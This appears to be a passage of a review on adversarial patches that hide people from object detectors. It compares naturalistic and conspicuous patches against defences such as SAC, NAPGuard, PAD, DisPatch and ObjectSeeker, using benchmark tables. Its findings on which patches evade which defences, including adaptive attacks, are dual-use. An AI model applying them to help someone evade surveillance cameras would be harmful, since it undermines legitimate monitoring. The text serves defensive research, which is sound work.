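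A simple check would be to take a finished natural patch and keep optimising its pixels with no limit on appearance, saving the strongest version found. That version can't be weaker than the original on the training images, and any improvement is a lower bound on how much the constraint had weakened the attack at that point. People could also rate patches saved along the way, which would show how much naturalness the attacker gives up for each further one-point drop in AP. None of the comparisons above does this, and none meets all the other conditions.

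## Do natural-looking patches escape defences that catch conspicuous ones?

A defence can search each photograph for a patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. Conspicuous patches often have busy, high-contrast textures and tend to resemble one another, and a defence can use either trait to find them. A natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog, may have neither trait. It could therefore get past a defence that stops a conspicuous patch, even if it is the weaker attack on an undefended detector.

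### What each defence relies on

Local gradients smoothing (LGS), one of the simplest defences, smooths regions where pixel values change abruptly. Zheng and colleagues explain that it is based on the assumption that these changes are more abrupt inside a patch than elsewhere. Another defence, Jedi, fills in the regions with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their pixel values are. A flat grey region has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common shades has 2 bits, and one with 16 has 4 bits. Both methods could miss a soft, evenly coloured picture, but they might react to a photograph of fur.

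*Segment and Complete* (2021), or SAC, trains a network to mark which pixels belong to a patch. The marked area may have holes or ragged edges, so a second step completes the shape. This step provably covers the whole patch if the marked area differs from the true one by no more than a certain number of pixels. It can't help if the network marks nothing, so the defence depends on new patches resembling those in its training data. Two other defences, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, train a detector to find patches, and NAPGuard is designed to find naturalistic ones in particular.

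*PAD* (2024), short for patch-agnostic defence, uses two cues that don't depend on what a patch depicts: its content has little to do with its surroundings, and its image quality differs from theirs because it was made separately. The image-quality cue works better for patches pasted in digitally. The content cue matters more for printed patches, because the camera captures the patch and the scene together. An adversarial picture of a dog on a shirt could trigger either cue, but so could a harmless print.

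NutNet and DIFFender use generative models, which have learned what ordinary images look like, to find regions that don't fit. Certified defences such as ObjectSeeker work without recognising the patch.

### Eleven defences in one benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested nine of these empirical defences and two certified ones. Their benchmark has 94,000 images, made with 94 patches. The 11 detectors were SSD, CenterNet, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, Deformable DETR and five versions of YOLO. Some attacks made the detectors report nonexistent objects, but the main results are for attacks that hide people. The table gives the AP for people, averaged over the detectors, and the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector.

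| Defence | What it relies on | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.8 s |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.4 s |
| SAC | Resemblance to known patches | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Ad-YOLO | Resemblance to known patches | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
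| NAPGuard | Resemblance to known patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.5 s |
| PAD | Mismatch with the surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 s |
| DIFFender | Mismatch with ordinary images | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |
| NutNet | Mismatch with ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |

NutNet did best overall and is fast. PAD did about as well but takes half a minute per image, which is too slow for live video.

Zheng and colleagues then tested six of the defences against three conspicuous attacks (the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues, T-SEA and the repeating texture) and two naturalistic ones (the GAN dogs and the diffusion patch of Lin and colleagues). The next table shows the average results for each group. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the area the defence marked and the real patch.

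| Defence | AP, conspicuous | AP, naturalistic | Overlap, conspicuous | Overlap, naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 72.4% | – | – |
| SAC | 53.3% | 72.4% | 25% | 1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 59.3% | 73.8% | 25% | 3% |
| NAPGuard | 73.9% | 77.6% | 64% | 23% |
| PAD | 71.6% | 83.9% | 22% | 22% |
| DIFFender | 53.1% | 69.8% | 10% | 11% |
| NutNet | 73.5% | 80.9% | 28% | 26% |

Naturalistic patches escape the three defences trained on known patches. SAC finds almost none of their area, and even NAPGuard finds a much smaller share than it does of conspicuous patches. PAD, DIFFender and NutNet each locate both kinds with about the same accuracy, whether that accuracy is high or low.

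However, a patch that escapes the defence doesn't necessarily hide its wearer better. With each of the six defences, AP is still lower on average for conspicuous patches than for naturalistic ones. SAC removes hardly any of the naturalistic patches, but these lower AP much less than conspicuous patches do when there is no defence. The gap between the two kinds narrows from 34 points without a defence to 4 with NAPGuard, so making a patch look natural reduces its relative effectiveness much less when NAPGuard is in use. In one case the order reverses. With NAPGuard, the naturalistic diffusion patch lowers AP to 74.0%, while the conspicuous T-SEA patch lowers it to 79.2%.

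The small gains in AP also don't prove that the defences failed. If the naturalistic patches work mainly by covering part of each person, painting them black doesn't help, because that part stays covered.

### Fine detail or unfamiliar pictures?

Zheng and colleagues blame the data distribution for the difficulty of detecting naturalistic patches. They say that conspicuous patches resemble each other and naturalistic ones are different, so a defence that has learned from conspicuous patches doesn't recognise naturalistic ones. Earlier researchers thought that the adversarial part of a patch lies mainly in its high frequencies, meaning its fine detail. This would make naturalistic patches hard to find because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. But when Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of the five kinds of patch, they found little difference between naturalistic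 and conspicuous ones.

They support this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images by the features a pretrained network extracts from them. By this measure, conspicuous patches were closer to each other than naturalistic ones were. But the measure works best on large collections, and the benchmark has only about seven patches per attack.

Retraining gives more direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the new data set, which includes naturalistic patches, and AP under the two naturalistic attacks rose by about 8 points on average. The largest of these gains was NAPGuard's against the diffusion patch, from 71.4% to 85.7%. The paper reports an overall average improvement of 15.09 points, but this falls to 12.5 points without one result, in which AP with SAC rose from 4.2% to 71.3% against the patch of Wu and colleagues.

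These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. A retrained network may use any cue that separates patches from photographs, including fine detail. Both naturalistic attacks were in the retraining data, and the two attacks left out of it were conspicuous. The experiment therefore shows that a defence can learn to catch the kinds of naturalistic patch it was trained on, but not that it would catch a new kind, which an attacker with an image generator can easily make by choosing a different subject.

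*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) also found that patch detectors struggle with unfamiliar patches. It trained classifiers to flag images that contain a patch. Accuracy reached 99% when the same patch was used for training and testing. When the classifiers were trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best method averaged 80% on COCO photographs and 77% on ImageNet. The paper doesn't report a test on naturalistic patches, so its results show only that even conspicuous patches can cause errors when they are unfamiliar. Flagging an image also doesn't help the object detector find a person hidden by the patch.

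Defences can also perform worse on new photographs. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard detected patches with an AP of 99.5% on INRIA images, but between 43% and 58% on four other data sets. It often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch. PAD sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

*SpaNN* (2025) reports better results on unfamiliar patches. Its method looks for regions that strongly activate the network, using many thresholds instead of one. On a harder set of six unseen patches, including one of the diffusion patches, NAPGuard's accuracy clearly dropped while SpaNN's hardly changed. But that set has 584 attacked images and only 16 clean ones. Labelling every image as attacked would be 97% accurate, so accuracy on this set is a poor measure of false alarms.

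### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to redraw the whole photograph, then keeps the redrawn version only where it differs strongly from the original. Because the model was trained on ordinary photographs, it should replace an adversarial pattern with something more typical.

The program lays a checkerboard of 32 × 32 cells over the image. The diffusion model redraws the black cells using the white ones as context, then the white cells using the black ones, which gives a complete new image. For every pixel, the program measures how far the new colour is from the old one, smooths these distances and sorts them into two groups. It then replaces the pixels whose distances fall in the higher group. If five pixels have smoothed distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.45, it replaces the last two.

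The sorting always produces two groups, so the program replaces some pixels even when the image has no patch. Replacing them does less harm than painting them black, because the new pixels should look much like the originals.

Ma and colleagues retrained the attacks against YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and applied the patches to every person in the INRIA test photographs. The table averages AP over the three detectors. The conspicuous patch comes from Thys and colleagues' method, and the naturalistic one comes from the GAN search.

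| Defence | No patch | Conspicuous patch | Naturalistic patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 55.5% | 76.6% |
| SAC | 92.4% | 62.0% | 76.1% |
| Jedi | 94.2% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| NutNet | 94.3% | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| PAD | 93.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| DisPatch | 95.1% | 92.2% | 89.0% |

DisPatch is the most effective defence against both patches, restoring about 96% of the AP lost to the conspicuous patch and 72% of the AP lost to the naturalistic one, so the naturalistic patch partly escapes it. With NutNet and DisPatch, the naturalistic patch becomes the stronger attack by 3 to 4 points. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, conspicuous patches were still stronger on average. In both tests, though, a good defence removes most of the advantage that conspicuous patches have against undefended detectors.

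None of the defences in the table reduces accuracy on clean photographs by much. SAC lowers AP by 1.5 points, although its designers reported no loss, and DisPatch raises it by 1.2. Ma and colleagues suggest that redrawing makes the photographs more like the detectors' training images, since the diffusion model was trained on the same data set. However, DisPatch slightly reduced average recall, from 71.8% to 70.5%, a measure that also depends on how closely the boxes fit.

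The defence takes about a third of a second per image, so it is better suited to analysing recorded footage than to use in a moving car. Ma and colleagues also tested it on a printed patch, but only a conspicuous one.

### Contrast at several scales

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look for strong contrast at several scales. Their method uses a wavelet transform, which at the finest scale compares the four pixels in each 2 × 2 block. For pixels $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, it calculates

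$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

and combines the three results into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. If both left pixels are 0.2 and both right pixels 0.8, the number is 0.6. If they are 0.45 and 0.50, it is 0.05. The program averages these numbers over neighbouring blocks and blurs areas where the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the procedure on larger blocks with a threshold adjusted to their size, so a soft picture may pass at the finest scale and still trigger the defence through its broad areas of light and dark.

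A faint pattern can get past the method, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with a detector trained on images with small adversarial changes. Against both, five GAN patches from Hu and colleagues left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 89.6% to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for a conspicuous patch made without knowledge of the defence and 96.1% without a patch. The naturalistic patches lowered AP slightly more than the conspicuous one, but hardly enough to hide anyone. Zhang and colleagues don't report AP for the same patches without the defence. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, the patches left an ordinary Faster R-CNN at 42% to 62%, so the defence probably helped a good deal.

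The combination barely reduces detection accuracy on clean INRIA images, but on the more varied clean images in COCO it lowers a stricter version of AP from 37.4% to 34.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also used the original videos of people wearing two printed outfits, one with the conspicuous repeating texture and the other with AdvCaT's camouflage, which raters had found fairly natural. Both outfits were made to fool an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

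| Defence | AP, repeating texture | AP, camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| LGS | 0.4% | 98.8% |
| Jedi | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| SAC | 60.8% | 5.9% |
| NAPGuard | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| Wavelet method alone | 85.9% | 19.0% |
| Specially trained detector alone | 99.0% | 100.0% |

The AdvCaT camouflage gets past SAC and the wavelet method, which do much better against the repeating texture. The texture gets past LGS, which does much better against the camouflage, probably because it detects the sharp edges of AdvCaT's small rectangles. The camouflage's muted colours give it too little contrast for the wavelet method. A pattern that looks ordinary to people can still have features that a program easily detects, so it is hard to predict from its appearance which defences it will escape.

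### Masking that ignores what the patch looks like

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that does not depend on what the patch looks like. The program draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. If a person wears a patch on their chest, blacking out everything below a line just above the patch hides it but leaves the head and shoulders visible, and an ordinary detector may recognise a person from those. The program then adds any boxes found only in the masked images to those from the full image and removes duplicates.

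The guarantee comes from checking every position a patch of a given size could take. If, for each position, some mask covers the whole patch and the detector still finds the object in the masked image, then no patch of that size can hide it. That image contains none of the patch, so it makes no difference whether the patch looked like noise or a realistic dog. The guarantee also holds if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

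The guarantee applies only to particular objects, and the program has to check each one. The earlier certified defence covered only about 30% of the objects in one data set and 10% in COCO, even when the patch was far from the object and filled 1% of the image. Xiang and colleagues report covering two to six times as many, but they mainly consider a single patch per image. This approach is poorly suited to camouflage over a whole outfit, since a mask that removes the camouflage leaves little of the person to detect.

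The guarantee also promises only a box with the right label that covers more than a chosen share of the object:

$$\frac{|b \cap b'|}{|b|} > T$$

where $b$ is the object's true box, $b'$ the detected one and $T$ the required share. If a person's box is 200 pixels high and the detector finds only the top 60, the share is 0.3. That satisfies the guarantee if $T$ is 0.2, but it counts as a miss in the usual calculation of AP.

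This may partly explain why certified defences score lower in ordinary tests. Against one conspicuous patch per image, Zheng and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.2% to 69.2%, while NutNet raised it to 87.4%. With two patches, ObjectSeeker still reached 68.9%. But in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where every person wore a patch, ObjectSeeker lowered Faster R-CNN's AP under the naturalistic attack from 71.3% to 27.4%. Even without patches, it lowered AP from 96.3% to 88.6%, whereas Xiang and colleagues report a loss of about 1%.

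### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of the results so far are for patches made without the defence in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account, as Sharif and colleagues did with eyeglass frames that fooled both a face recogniser and a network trained to spot attacks.

Zhang and colleagues adapted both the conspicuous patch and the camouflage to each defence. Against the conspicuous patch, an ordinary Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.0% without a defence. Its AP fell to 24.8% with LGS but rose to 47.0% with NAPGuard, 57.7% with SAC and 64.4% with Jedi. Against the adaptive camouflage, no defence kept this detector's AP above 5%.

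The wavelet method and the specially trained detector held up better together. The next table shows AP in adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN.

| Attack | Specially trained detector | With the wavelet method added |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous patch | 55.5% | 88.0% |
| Repeating texture | 29.1% | 70.1% |
| AdvCaT camouflage | 39.6% | 54.6% |

Adding the wavelet defence turned the camouflage from the weaker of the two clothing attacks into the stronger, the clearest case here of a defence giving a natural-looking pattern an advantage. On two other detectors, the camouflage was already stronger, and the defence widened its lead from 12 to 35 points of AP on FCOS and from 6 to 14 on YOLOv8. Zhang and colleagues point out that the limited set of camouflage colours keeps the pattern's contrast low, which probably explains the advantage.

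Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that adaptive attacks can bypass many defences. SAC and LGS were easy to defeat, although *Segment and Complete* had reported that SAC withstood strong adaptive attacks. PAD was largely unaffected, probably because its segmentation model is complex and gives the attacker little useful gradient. Defences often look more robust when their own designers test them, because the designers may not find the best attack.

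The same caution applies to DisPatch, the only defence here with results for adaptive naturalistic patches. Ma and colleagues reported that YOLOv3's AP with DisPatch was 84.0% under the original naturalistic attack and between 84.5% and 86.8% under the adaptive ones. The adaptive patches changed less when the diffusion model redrew them, but they were much weaker against the undefended detector. This suggests a trade-off between fooling the detector and resisting changes during redrawing. However, Ma and colleagues tried only one form of adaptive attack, and a different one might do better.

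### Use outside research

Researchers made all the attacks in these experiments, including the printed ones. Ma and colleagues give one hypothetical example of where a defence might matter. Transport for London has been introducing computer vision in the Underground since 2024 to detect crime and unsafe behaviour, and someone could wear a patch to avoid detection or trigger a false alarm. Ma and colleagues cite no case of anyone doing this. Defence tests measure what a patch could do to a particular detector, so they can't show whether people have used such patches against working camera systems. Successful patches would also be hard to count, because a missed person leaves no alert for an operator to investigate.
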